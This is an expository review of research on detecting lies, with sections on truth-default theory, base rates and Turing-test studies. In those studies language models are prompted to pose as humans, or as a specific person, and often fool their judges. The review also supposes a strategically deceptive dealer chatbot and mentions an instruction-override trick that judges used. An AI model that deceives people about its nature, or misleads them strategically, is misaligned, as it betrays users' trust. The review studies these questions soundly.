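Levine describes a field trial by Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando in which security agents at international airports screened mock passengers travelling under false pretences. Agents trained to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while agents who questioned passengers about the content of their stories caught about two-thirds.

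### Combining many cues

Cues that are weak individually might still be useful in combination. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, examined this in 144 samples of senders, who produced 26,866 messages. Each study predicted lying from at least two cues, and the average correlation between prediction and truth was .52.

Part of that success is luck, because each study chose the best weights for its cues after seeing which messages were lies. Hartwig and Bond estimate that the same formulas would achieve a correlation of .42 on new messages, which corresponds to about 68% accuracy, well above the 54% that human receivers manage. But researchers built the formulas from many statements made in similar circumstances, knowing which ones were true, and receivers don't have that advantage.

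Levine doubts that the formulas would do so well in a new setting. In the average study, the strongest single cue had a correlation of .43 with lying, but no cue comes close to that when averaged across studies. One reason is that a cue picked afterwards as the strongest may owe part of its correlation to chance. If a researcher measured ten cues, unrelated to each other or to lying, in 64 people (about the average number of senders in these studies), the strongest cue would still typically have a correlation of around .24. The remaining gap suggests that some cues really do distinguish lies from truths in one study but not in the next.

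In a 2005 training experiment, Levine and colleagues taught some participants four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, and taught others four that it had found to be irrelevant. The people who learned the supposedly valid cues did worse than both the other trained group and people with no training. When the researchers later coded the recordings, they found that three of the four supposedly valid cues were reversed, so these particular liars showed the behaviour expected of honest people.

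The recordings came from only two senders, who differed from each other far more than their lies differed from their truths. The difference between the senders reached *d* = 2.72 on one cue, while the significant differences between lies and truths ranged from 0.20 to 0.35. An observer who doesn't know how a person normally speaks can easily mistake a personal habit for a sign of lying.

UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke's research on high-stakes cases, in which people who may be murderers make deceptive appeals. Her team found that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language could together predict truthfulness with 90% accuracy, but the findings did not hold up when she tested them on new cases.

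The 68% estimate does not settle the disagreement. Hartwig and Bond obtained it with a statistical correction, not by testing a formula from one study on another. The correction allows for luck in the choice of weights but not for cues that change direction with the speaker or the situation, so the figure is probably too high for a formula meant for use everywhere.

### Evidence on leakage

Hartwig and Bond also used the 144 samples to test the leakage hypothesis, which holds that strong emotion gives liars away. If it does, a combination of cues should predict serious lies better than trivial ones. The correlation between cues and deception was .55 for highly motivated senders and .54 for those with no special motivation. It was .55 for messages accompanied by strong emotion and .51 for the rest. Neither difference was significant.

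The highly motivated group came mostly from real criminal investigations, so this is a fairer test than offering students a prize, but the group contained only 16 samples. Some researchers also suspect that high-stakes lies produce different cues, not just stronger ones, and this analysis could not test that possibility.

Hartwig and Bond suggest that a tense situation affects honest people as much as liars. This fits the earlier finding that people who are motivated to be believed look more dishonest whether or not they are lying.

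### Words alone

Several of the better-supported cues to lying are in the words, which is encouraging for someone reading text. Liars give fewer details, particularly sensory ones, and their stories are somewhat less logical and less plausible. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, the mix of visual, vocal and verbal cues did not significantly affect how well the cues predicted lying.

Some verbal cues had almost no correlation with lying in DePaulo's data, including the number of words such as "I" and "me" (−.01) and the length of the answer (−.04). There is also some evidence that motivated liars take more care over their words than their manner. In a 1983 experiment by DePaulo and colleagues, lies by motivated people were harder to detect than other lies when judges had only the words, but easier when judges could also observe nonverbal behaviour.

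An obvious simple rule for detecting lies is to judge a statement only by how detailed it is. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked judges to do this in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. Judges who followed the rule did better than those who used whatever cues they liked.

This result can be reconciled with the lens model, which suggests that people already pay attention to roughly the right things. A rule could help even people whose beliefs are sound, because it makes them more consistent. It stops them from trusting one vague story because the speaker seems competent and doubting another because the speaker looks away. A later paper from the same group, *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* (2024), however, attributes poor lie detection partly to false beliefs about nonverbal cues.

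The average difference in detail between lies and truths limits how much improvement to expect. With DePaulo's figure of *d* = 0.30, a judge who measured detail perfectly would be right 56% of the time. Hartwig and Bond's recalculation (r = −.20) gives 58%. A much larger gain in an experiment would mean that its lies and truths differed in detail more than usual, and the rule might work less well on other material.

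The rule is also harder to apply to a single statement than to a set of them. Someone who reads twenty accounts of the same event soon learns how much detail is normal, but a buyer who asks one seller about one car has nothing to compare the answer with. The seller can also add details if he knows what the buyer is looking for.

### Language models as judges of human lies

Language models offer another way to test whether judges miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because the signs are weak. A model has learned from far more text than anyone could read, and it might pick up patterns that people miss. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), written for Michigan State University, describes 12 experiments in which David Markowitz, Levine and their colleagues tested this. They gave recordings of people to more than 19,000 AI "participants", which had to decide whether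 each speaker was lying and explain why. The researchers varied whether the recordings included video or only sound, the background information, the share of lies and the persona that the AI adopted.

In one experiment, AI judges correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, because they called most statements lies. With equal numbers of lies and truths, their accuracy would be about 53%.

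These figures imply a d′ of about 0.21, close to the human average of 0.24. The AI judges had the opposite bias to people but about the same ability to tell lies from truths. The comparison is rough because the human average comes from other recordings, but the similarity is what one would expect if the recordings contained little useful information for any judge.

Across the 12 experiments, the AI was generally much less accurate than people, though it matched them in short interrogations. The 19,000 participants were all personas running on the model that the researchers used, so they provide weaker evidence than 19,000 independent participants would. A newer model might do better.

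The AI's bias changed with the setting. Like people, it tended to judge statements that someone made about their friends to be true. Markowitz concludes that this sensitivity to context did not make the AI better at spotting lies.

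## Truth-default theory and the base rate of lies

In most lie-detection experiments, researchers tell participants that some of the messages are lies and ask them to decide which. People buying a car or reading a chatbot's answer get no such warning. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine (2014) builds an account of deception around this difference. He argues that people normally believe what others tell them without considering that it could be false. This usually serves them well, because most messages are honest, but it leaves them open to the occasional lie.

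### The default state and what ends it

The truth-default differs from truth bias in that the receiver doesn't consider whether a message is a lie. A receiver who shows truth bias by calling most messages true in an experiment has at least considered the question for each one. A buyer in the truth-default state hears the seller say "No accidents" and moves on to the price without wondering whether the seller is honest.

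If Levine is right, the 54% figure overstates how well people catch lies when nobody has told them to look. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) puts unprompted accuracy on lies near zero. His favourite example comes from psychology experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect the impostor. This is an observation from his field's experience, not a measured rate, and participants have little reason to be on guard. Still, the assistant deceives them face to face, often for a whole session.

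Something has to end the default state before a person will consider deception. Levine calls this a trigger, and lists several kinds. The car buyer might encounter any of them:

- a motive, such as learning that the seller earns a commission;
- a dishonest manner, if he seems shifty or evasive;
- an inconsistency, if he first says he has owned the car for two years and later says five;
- a conflict with something she knows, such as a door that someone has plainly repainted;
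- a warning from someone else, perhaps a friend who bought a bad car there.

A weak trigger may do nothing. If the trigger is strong enough to cross a threshold, the buyer becomes suspicious, examines what the seller has told her and looks for evidence. She concludes that he is lying only if what she finds crosses a second threshold. If the seller explains that he repainted the door after a scratch, she may remain suspicious or go back to believing him. *A Beacon of Trustworthiness* (2025) notes that Levine's theory implies that people who leave the default state eventually return to it.

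### Why belief usually pays

Levine regards the truth default as adaptive. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for general readers, he imagines a world where nobody could presume honesty. People would have to assess every piece of information they received, which would make it very hard to learn from others or cooperate with them. He argues that people rarely need to be this careful in practice, because others are typically honest unless they have a reason not to be.

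Surveys of how often people lie support part of truth-default theory. Levine reports in *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of his research, that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so the average number of lies per day describes hardly anyone. For example, if 95 people out of 100 tell no lies today and the other five tell 20 each, the average is one lie per person, though nobody tells exactly one. The surveys rely on people's own reports, and those who lie most may also misreport how much they lie.

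Levine uses a different minority to explain why accuracy is a little above 50%. He proposes that a few people are such bad liars that almost everyone catches them, while the rest are about as believable when they lie as when they tell the truth. The averages reported by Bond and DePaulo allow a rough estimate of how many bad liars this would take. Receivers called 38.7% of truths and 47.6% of lies "lie". If a share t of liars always gave themselves away, and receivers treated the others just like honest people, then

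0.476 = t + (1 − t) × 0.387

and t is about 0.14, or one liar in seven. The same averages would also result if every liar were slightly easier to doubt than an honest person, so they can't confirm the explanation. It does warn against assuming that a small average difference applies equally to every speaker, let alone to a chatbot.

In the adaptive argument, Levine considers trust highly advantageous where most communication is honest and being fooled does little harm. Suspicion is more useful where deception is common or its consequences are serious.

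### The Park-Levine model

How common lies are in a given setting is their *base rate*. In 2001, Hee Sun Park and Levine published a simple model of how it affects accuracy. Let p be the share of messages that are true, T the accuracy on truths and L the accuracy on lies. A receiver judges a share p of the messages with accuracy T and the rest with accuracy L, so

overall accuracy = p × T + (1 − p) × L.

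This can be rearranged as L + p × (T − L), which increases linearly with the share of truths as long as people judge truths more accurately than lies. They usually do, because of truth bias.

On Bond and DePaulo's averages, receivers correctly judge 61.3% of truths (T) and 47.6% of lies (L). If 900 of 1,000 messages are true, receivers will accept 552 truths and catch 48 lies, for an overall accuracy of 60%. But they will also mistake 348 truths for lies, so only 48 of their 396 "lie" verdicts, or 12%, will be right.

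| Share of messages that are true | Overall accuracy | "Lie" verdicts that are right | "True" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 54% |
| 90% | 60% | 12% | 91% |
| 99% | 61% | 1% | 99% |

The receivers' ability to tell a lie from a truth is the same in every row, so the rise in accuracy from 54% to 61% doesn't reflect greater skill. In the lower two rows, someone who believed everything would be more accurate than the receivers.

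The model treats T and L as fixed whatever the share of truths. Levine, Park and colleagues tested this in 2006 and reported that accuracy changed linearly with the base rate, as the model predicts. But T and L might both change if people knew the base rate, because a receiver who learned that nearly everyone was lying might call many more messages lies.

### Suspicion of every answer

A chatbot user who reads about deceptive AI and decides to distrust everything the chatbot writes might judge its messages less accurately overall if most of them are true. Levine reports that in experiments with people, suspicion's gains in accuracy on lies and losses in accuracy on truths roughly cancel out, but that is because half the messages are lies. If 90% of messages are true, and suspicion adds 10 points to accuracy on lies and takes 10 points from accuracy on truths, overall accuracy falls by 8 points.

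Extreme suspicion lowers accuracy much more. Suppose a user with the average receiver's ability, a d′ of about 0.23 on the figures above, becomes suspicious enough to catch 80% of lies. Under the bell-curve model, she also rejects 73% of truths. If 100 of 1,000 answers are lies, she rejects 738 answers, of which only 80 are lies. She now judges 32% of the answers correctly, compared with 60% before.

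Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the ordinary level of suspicion, an answer that seems to her like a lie has only a 12% chance of being one. Rejecting it makes sense only if believing a lie would do at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a truth (0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.3). With one lie in 100 answers, it would have to do about 80 times as much harm. That might be true for a drug dose but hardly for a film recommendation. Checking the answer is often much less trouble than making either mistake, so a vague suspicion is a better reason to check the answer than to disbelieve it.

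These figures are only illustrative for chatbots, because the 61% and 48% come from judgements of people. The base rate of deception also varies with the subject, and it is not the same as the share of answers that are wrong. CounterPunch's *When Algorithms Break the News* (2025) describes a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union in which AI assistants misrepresented news content about 45% of the time, and about 20% of responses had major accuracy problems. The study counted errors whatever their cause, and newer assistants may do better. Frequently checking those assistants' answers about the news would have been worth the effort even if none of the answers were deceptive.

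### How people find lies in daily life

Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that people rarely discover lies from the liar's behaviour at the time. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) found the same when they asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they found out. The students had relied on physical evidence, information from other people, confessions, and conflicts with something they already knew.

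Sánchez and Masip (2020) point out in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* that people still believe behaviour reveals lies, even though in their own experience they discover lies in other ways.

Students in this kind of survey can describe only lies they eventually discovered, and lies that leave evidence are more likely to be discovered. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all lies is discovered, or how often someone had a correct hunch that they never confirmed. They do show that when people become sure enough of a lie to remember it as one, their certainty usually comes from something other than the liar's manner.

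People also have social reasons to wait for evidence, since a mistaken accusation can damage the accuser's reputation (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016). Ten Brinke and colleagues argue that the unconscious mind may detect lies that people miss when asked directly. Levine disagrees, and expects people to believe unless something prompts them to doubt. He argues that intuitive judgements rest mostly on a speaker's overall manner, so they help only when that manner matches the speaker's honesty.

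Believing a fraudster can cost a person a lot of money. The editorial *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* describes a survey by Junger and colleagues of people whom fraudsters had cheated or nearly cheated. Knowledge about fraud had protected about half of those who escaped. Those who lost money thought they might have avoided the loss by looking for more information or paying closer attention. Memory and hindsight may have shaped these answers, but knowing how a particular fraud works is a more specific defence than general mistrust.

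### Content in context and diagnostic questions

Levine's advice for detecting lies follows from how people find them. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) separates three things a listener can attend to. Cues are specific behaviours that someone could count, such as pauses or details given. Demeanour is the overall impression, such as confidence or friendliness. Content is what the statement means. Levine advises interviewers to ignore cues and demeanour and assess the content using what they know about the situation.

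His example is an article that reports 36% accuracy at detecting lies. A reader who knows nothing about the field will see only that accuracy was poor. A reader of the same article who knows that studies average 54%, and that most fall within a few points of that, will find the number implausible and look for a mistake.

In an experiment by Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010), people were better at detecting lies about a crime when they had background information about it, such as where it took place and what the thief stole. *ALIED* (Street, 2015) reports that this information helped only when participants were encouraged to attend to it. People who have useful information may therefore still go by how the speaker comes across.

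In a 2013 experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues, people judged almost every statement correctly when they knew the speakers' incentives, which perfectly predicted who would lie. When people could also observe the speakers' behaviour, accuracy fell to just under 80%, because the behaviour distracted them from the incentives.

Questions can produce useful content too, but just asking more of them doesn't help. People are more likely to believe an answer when they have heard someone question the speaker, even if the answer is identical, and their accuracy doesn't improve. Levine calls this the *probing effect*. A user who asks an AI system "Are you sure?" and gets a confident yes may be more convinced without being better informed.

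A *diagnostic* question is one that liars and honest people tend to answer differently, or whose answer someone can check. "Is this car reliable?" is a poor question because every seller will say yes. "May my mechanic inspect it tomorrow?" is better because an honest seller has less reason to refuse. Levine recommends investigating before interviewing, so that the interviewer knows what to ask and can recognise a false answer. In experiments published in 2010 and 2014, he and his colleagues found that the choice of questions greatly affected accuracy. Street cites results from Levine's group as among the few that approach perfect accuracy.

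The main objection to these results is that the researchers made the clues informative. Incentives that perfectly reveal whether someone is lying are rare outside a laboratory, as Street acknowledges, and so is background information relevant to the lie. The results show how accurately people can judge when they have good evidence, but not how often they will have it. This approach also works better for some lies than others. Crime reports and service records can contradict a claim about a theft or a crash, but there may be nothing to check if someone lies about liking a film.

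When lies are rare, even a skilled judge can be wrong about most of the messages they call lies. If one message in ten is a lie, a judge who is 80% accurate on both truths and lies would be right in only 31% of their "lie" verdicts. Accuracy of 98% would raise that to 84%. This is a reason to prefer evidence that settles a particular claim, such as an accident record, over trying to improve judgement in general.

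### Street's adaptive account

Street's Adaptive Lie Detector account (ALIED) explains differently why people tend to believe others. Street distinguishes information about a particular statement, such as its level of detail, from information about statements in general, such as "salespeople often lie to me". When information about the particular statement is weak, people rely on the general information. On this account, truth bias is an informed guess based on the experience that most people are honest, so people who expect lies should be biased toward disbelief.

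Bayes' rule shows why this would be sensible. After some evidence, the odds that a statement is a lie equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times as often that evidence accompanies a lie as a truth. Receivers in Bond and DePaulo's data said "lie" 1.23 times as often for lies as for truths. For a stronger clue, suppose that sellers who are hiding a crash refuse an inspection 30 times as often as honest ones.

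| | One seller in ten lies | Half of sellers lie |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lie when the seller merely seems dishonest | 12% | 55% |
| Chance of a lie when he refuses an inspection | 77% | 97% |

If a seller merely seems dishonest, whether a lie is more likely than not depends on the base rate. A refusal makes a lie likely in either setting. Researchers have since tested whether people behave this way. They taught participants how informative certain cues were, then told them either that most speakers would lie or that most would be honest. What participants were told about the speakers affected their judgments when the cues were uninformative, but had little or no effect when the cues were highly informative.

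Street also cites an experiment in which people who could answer "unsure" showed less truth bias than people who had to choose between "lie" and "truth". Part of the bias measured in the laboratory may therefore come from forcing people to guess. He recommends that people withhold judgement when they have no good evidence, which a chatbot user can always do.

He criticizes truth-default theory for being hard to test. Its list of triggers is open-ended, so a supporter could count anything that makes someone doubt a statement as a trigger. Levine makes a similar complaint about cue theories, whose defenders can always blame the absence of emotions on low stakes.

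Testing people who expect most speakers to lie could separate the theories. ALIED implies that their accuracy should rise as lies become more common, reversing the slope of the Park-Levine line. If belief is a fixed default, their accuracy should fall. Street points to police officers, who expect suspects to lie and tend to judge statements as lies. But Levine writes on his web page, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, that he has never found a bias towards "lie" in his own data, even among people he had made highly suspicious.

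A reversed slope would favour Street, but Levine could reply that people asked to judge honesty in an experiment have already left the default state, and that knowing most speakers lie is itself a trigger. Measuring effort seems a better test. Levine says that doubt requires effort, so people with a demanding second task should doubt less. In a 1997 study that Street cites, suspicious people made about as many "lie" judgements with such a task as without it. This fits ALIED better, but Levine's claim is strongest for people who aren't already suspicious. Researchers would need to detect spontaneous doubt without mentioning honesty, then test whether it takes extra effort when lies are common.

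The two theories may differ little in practice. In their joint comparison, *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) conclude that the theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour, though they propose different processes. Under either theory, a person used to honest communication will usually believe a statement if they have no evidence against it.

### Default belief in chatbots

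*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) extends truth-default theory to AI and misinformation. It begins with students who used references that an AI had hallucinated. Levine argues that most information is accurate enough and that fact-checking is the best way to find out when it is not, but that people don't consider whether something is true unless a trigger makes them. A fluent paragraph with a neatly formatted reference gives a student no obvious reason to look the reference up.

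The example shows that the students didn't check, or didn't act on what they found. It is weaker evidence that they were in a truth-default state, because a student who had doubts but was short of time could have handed in the same essay. When people follow bad advice from an AI, the evidence is ambiguous for the same reason. To test the theory, researchers would need to know whether people had considered that a claim might be false before anyone raised the possibility.

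In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 154 people rate news fragments for how legitimate they seemed and whether a human or a machine had written them. The average ratings did not differ significantly between human and AI text. But being asked to rate legitimacy is itself a trigger for suspicion, so despite its title, the study does not test what people do when they simply read.

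There is reason to expect the default to carry over to chatbot conversations, where most of Levine's triggers are weak or missing. A chatbot has no body language that could seem dishonest, its answers are usually coherent, and people often ask it about subjects they know little about. It also has no obvious motive to mislead them. The lack of a motive doesn't make its answers reliable, though, because hallucinations result from technical weaknesses, which *New sources of inaccuracy* contrasts with the origins of human misinformation.

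Warnings from other people are the exception among Levine's triggers. *Generative AI and Disinformation* observes that the media and other institutions now warn the public about AI and deception. But a general warning doesn't help people tell a false answer from a true one, and it may lead to the indiscriminate suspicion that is so harmful when most answers are accurate.

Truth-default theory may not extend to chatbots. Levine argues that people believe each other by default because most communication between them is honest, but users may believe a chatbot for another reason, such as thinking that computers are good with facts. Their reason affects what would change their minds. Evidence that a person lied once can make everything else they say suspect, but a user who thinks of the chatbot as a reference work may treat an error as an isolated mistake, like a misprint.

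Suppose the default does carry over. If a chatbot always seems honest and a user always believes it, then in the Park-Levine model T is 100%, L is 0%, and her accuracy equals the share of its answers that are true. When 99% of the answers are true and the stakes are low, believing by default works well for her. Her accuracy is the same whether or not other users receive the same false answers.

People are more likely to discover a false answer when they can check it with independent sources. Suppose a buyer asks three independent mechanics about a fault, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If all three got their answer from the same chatbot, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance rises to one in ten. People discover most lies through evidence and other people, but other people are a weaker check on a flaw that repeats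 across millions of conversations if they have asked the same model. One advantage of this repetition is that a single person who finds the flaw can report it, and the developer may be able to correct it for everyone.

Asking a different model to judge an AI's answer is not a reliable substitute for checking it. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, language models classified between 67% and 99% of messages as true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. One of them, GPT-4, showed no suspicion of deception unless someone asked it to assess honesty. Those models are now old, and the AI judges in Markowitz and Levine's experiments sometimes had the opposite bias. Checking a claim requires comparing it with a source, whichever way the judge is biased.

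A high overall rate of true answers is also less reassuring if a chatbot is strategically deceptive, because its false answers would cluster where they served its goal. A car dealer's chatbot could answer 99 questions correctly, including ones about fuel consumption and opening hours, and give a false answer only about whether a car had been in a crash. A buyer who checked a few answers at random would probably find them all correct, so she would do better to check the ones that affect the sale.

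## Turing tests: judging whether a partner is human

Turing tests measure how well people notice one kind of deception, a machine posing as a person. The judge sees only text and has good reason to be suspicious.

### The three-party test

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the current standard version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the judge then decides which one is. If judges can't reliably pick the right one, the machine passes.

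A machine that passes a Turing test has made its judges falsely believe it is human, usually with the help of made-up details such as its job or what it ate for lunch. Cameron Jones, who ran the main recent tests, calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The deception is instructed, because the prompt tells the model to pass as human.

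The judges know that exactly one partner is a machine, so they start outside Levine's truth-default state. They can also compare the partners directly, which is easier than judging one message at a time. Under the bell-curve model, someone shown one lie and one truth picks out the lie with probability Φ(d′/√2). The average d′ for human lie detection is 0.24, which gives 57%, compared with at most 55% for single messages.

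### Five-minute conversations

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and first reported the results in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. Judges had five minutes and saw their chats with the human and the machine side by side. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that they didn't arrive instantly.

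The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. ELIZA was included as a check, since judges who couldn't identify even ELIZA as a machine were probably guessing. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B were each tested with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background about the game and recent news. The *persona prompt* also gave it a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

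The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges recognised ELIZA in about 77% of games, so the test could detect an obvious difference. They did no better than guessing against LLaMa with a persona.

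Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have picked it about half the time, so its messages must have differed from people's in ways that judges noticed but mistook for signs of a human. Someone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that the human partners might have done as well if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

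Hartwig and Bond attribute most errors in detecting human lies to weak cues, but judges facing GPT-4.5 seem to have relied on cues that favored the wrong answer.

GPT-4o's score of 21% may understate how well it can pass as human, because it had only the minimal prompt. GPT-4.5 scored just 36% with the same prompt. In an earlier experiment where each judge talked to a single partner, people judged GPT-4o with a persona prompt to be human 77% of the time.

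### What judges asked and noticed

Most judges made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about daily life or personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Judges asked outright whether their partner was human in 19% of games. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic.

Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so such answers may be easy to imitate. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a model drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

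Judges most often based their verdicts on linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a "human" turn of phrase, followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Many gave only a gut feeling. But judges were most accurate when they cited how directly a partner handled questions, or a partner's ignorance of something any AI would know.

Judges' beliefs about emotion and humour sometimes led them to mistake even ELIZA for a human. Some judged it human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

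Prolific participants asked about emotions more often than the students did and were less accurate. But the students did better with almost every strategy, so this difference is weak evidence against emotional questions. The students may have gained more from having a fellow student as the human partner, since they could ask about campus lunch spots or current slang. Jones and Bergen also didn't assign strategies to judges, so their data can't establish that any question causes better judgements.

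### Newer models and longer conversations

Newer models have since replaced all of these. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a 15-minute limit, OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. The 205 Prolific participants picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

This largely answers the objection that five minutes is too short. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before and still did no better than guessing against either language model. The extra time may have helped a little. LLaMa, the only language model in both experiments, saw its score among Prolific participants fall from 65% to 56%, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

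Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, in Finnish in May 2026. They expected it to fail because models learn from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. The 36 participants had no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 participants chose the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

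Those long games contained less conversation than their length suggests, because the typical judge asked five questions and had to answer another player's questions in between. The sample is also small. If undecided verdicts are treated as guesses, the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about one third and two thirds, so it doesn't rule out some skill. The researchers had also told the model roughly how long the human's answer was, which removed length as a clue.

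The reasons that judges gave after each question are more informative. When they judged by language, they were wrong considerably more often than right. In 23 cases a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that the partner was human. Two of those verdicts were correct, 15 wrong and six undecided.

Segersven and Henttonen use one exchange to illustrate how style misled people. A judge asked both partners what tips they would give their ten-year-old self. One advised worrying less about other people's opinions, in casual Finnish with a comma missing. The other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as the human because of the missing comma and a colloquial verb, and did not mention the advice itself.

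Judges did somewhat better when they considered memories, tastes and other signs of a personal life. They did best when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, although there were only 24 such cases and the advantage was not statistically significant.

In earlier games of this kind, with people as the impostors, language had been the most accurate cue, because someone pretending to belong to a group tends to get its way of speaking slightly wrong. GPT-5.2 had instructions to write casually, with incomplete sentences and small hesitations, and it could follow them. Language therefore became a misleading cue when the impostor was a model, much as supposedly valid cues to lying reversed in Levine's training experiment.

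### Who wrote the character

Because the persona prompt was so important, one could object that a clever researcher, rather than the model, fooled the judges. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that a developer could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They concede that the models couldn't easily infer from the minimal prompt how to seem human.

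GPT-5.2 did better at this in the Finnish test. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible impostor, so they didn't need to know how to write one themselves. Its prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. It also included instructions to avoid lists, textbook structure, overly balanced arguments and constant friendly validation. The researchers used this prompt, adding only the instruction about length.

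Who wrote the character makes little difference to the person reading the messages. Judges recognised GPT-4.5 and LLaMa in more than 60% of the games with the minimal prompt, which suggests that a model's default manner gives it away to some extent. But a few lines of instruction can remove that manner, and the reader has no way of knowing whether someone has added them.

### Where people do better

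Most judges in these experiments were students or members of the public with no special training. Jones and Bergen found no consistent relation between accuracy and age, knowledge of language models or how often people used chatbots. This is some evidence that experience doesn't help, but it isn't a test of experts. They suggest that future experiments recruit specialists in AI or psychology, pay judges for correct answers, and let them practise with feedback.

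Russell and colleagues (2025) found that people who use chatbots heavily are good at recognising articles written by AI. This skill may not carry over to conversation. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges who often used chatbots were no more accurate than the others. Their partners' messages were limited to 300 characters, which gives habits of phrasing and structure less chance to recur than a long article does. A model playing a character who types carelessly on a phone may also produce few of the habits that heavy users have learned to expect.

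People have also done better in some conversations. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier online game, Human or Not?, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted with a single partner for two minutes. Players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot, so they must have been right more than 68% of the time with human partners. That implies a d′ above 0.7, about three times the average for detecting human lies. The bots ran on an older generation of models.

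Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four, then asked everyone to identify the humans. They conclude that people still leave recognisable but ambiguous traces in what they write. Participants made several unexpected mistakes. A group chat may be harder for a model than a direct interview, because it has to join in at the right moments as well as answer questions.

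Machines still seem easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 70% of spoken dialogues between two humans and 84% of those between a human and a machine. Across all the dialogues, people were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45% and the best of them reached 63%. A user who suspects that a voice is artificial would therefore gain little by asking one of those models for a second opinion.

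### Imitating someone the judge knows

A model that plays an invented 19-year-old only has to resemble some plausible person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task called the Personal Imitation Game. The judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be the same person, someone the judge knows, and has to decide which one is telling the truth. The three discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. This keeps judges away from questions that would settle the matter at once, such as what they gave the person for their last birthday.

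Even without an AI, judges in ten groups of three friends picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing.

The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a since-retired Google model, a personality profile of him, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system also retrieved relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages that he and his contacts had exchanged over about ten years. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for two to 13 years, served as judges.

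In ten rounds, a friend had to choose between the AI and another friend, both posing as the author, and the AI won seven. In another 20 rounds, the author played as himself against the AI, and his friends chose him in 13. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The 95% confidence interval for the friends' accuracy in those 20 rounds runs from 43% to 82%, so they may have been fairly good at recognising him or no better than chance.

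None of the friends knew that an AI was playing. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected it. Being asked could have given some of them the idea, so fewer may have suspected it during the game.

Of the seven friends who chose the AI over the author, five said they relied on writing style. Others thought the AI overdid his style, with too many emojis, the same greeting three times, or an expression he normally saves for the end of a conversation. Friends also noticed that it summarised what others had written instead of contributing, gave vague answers, and didn't push back when one of them called it incompetent.

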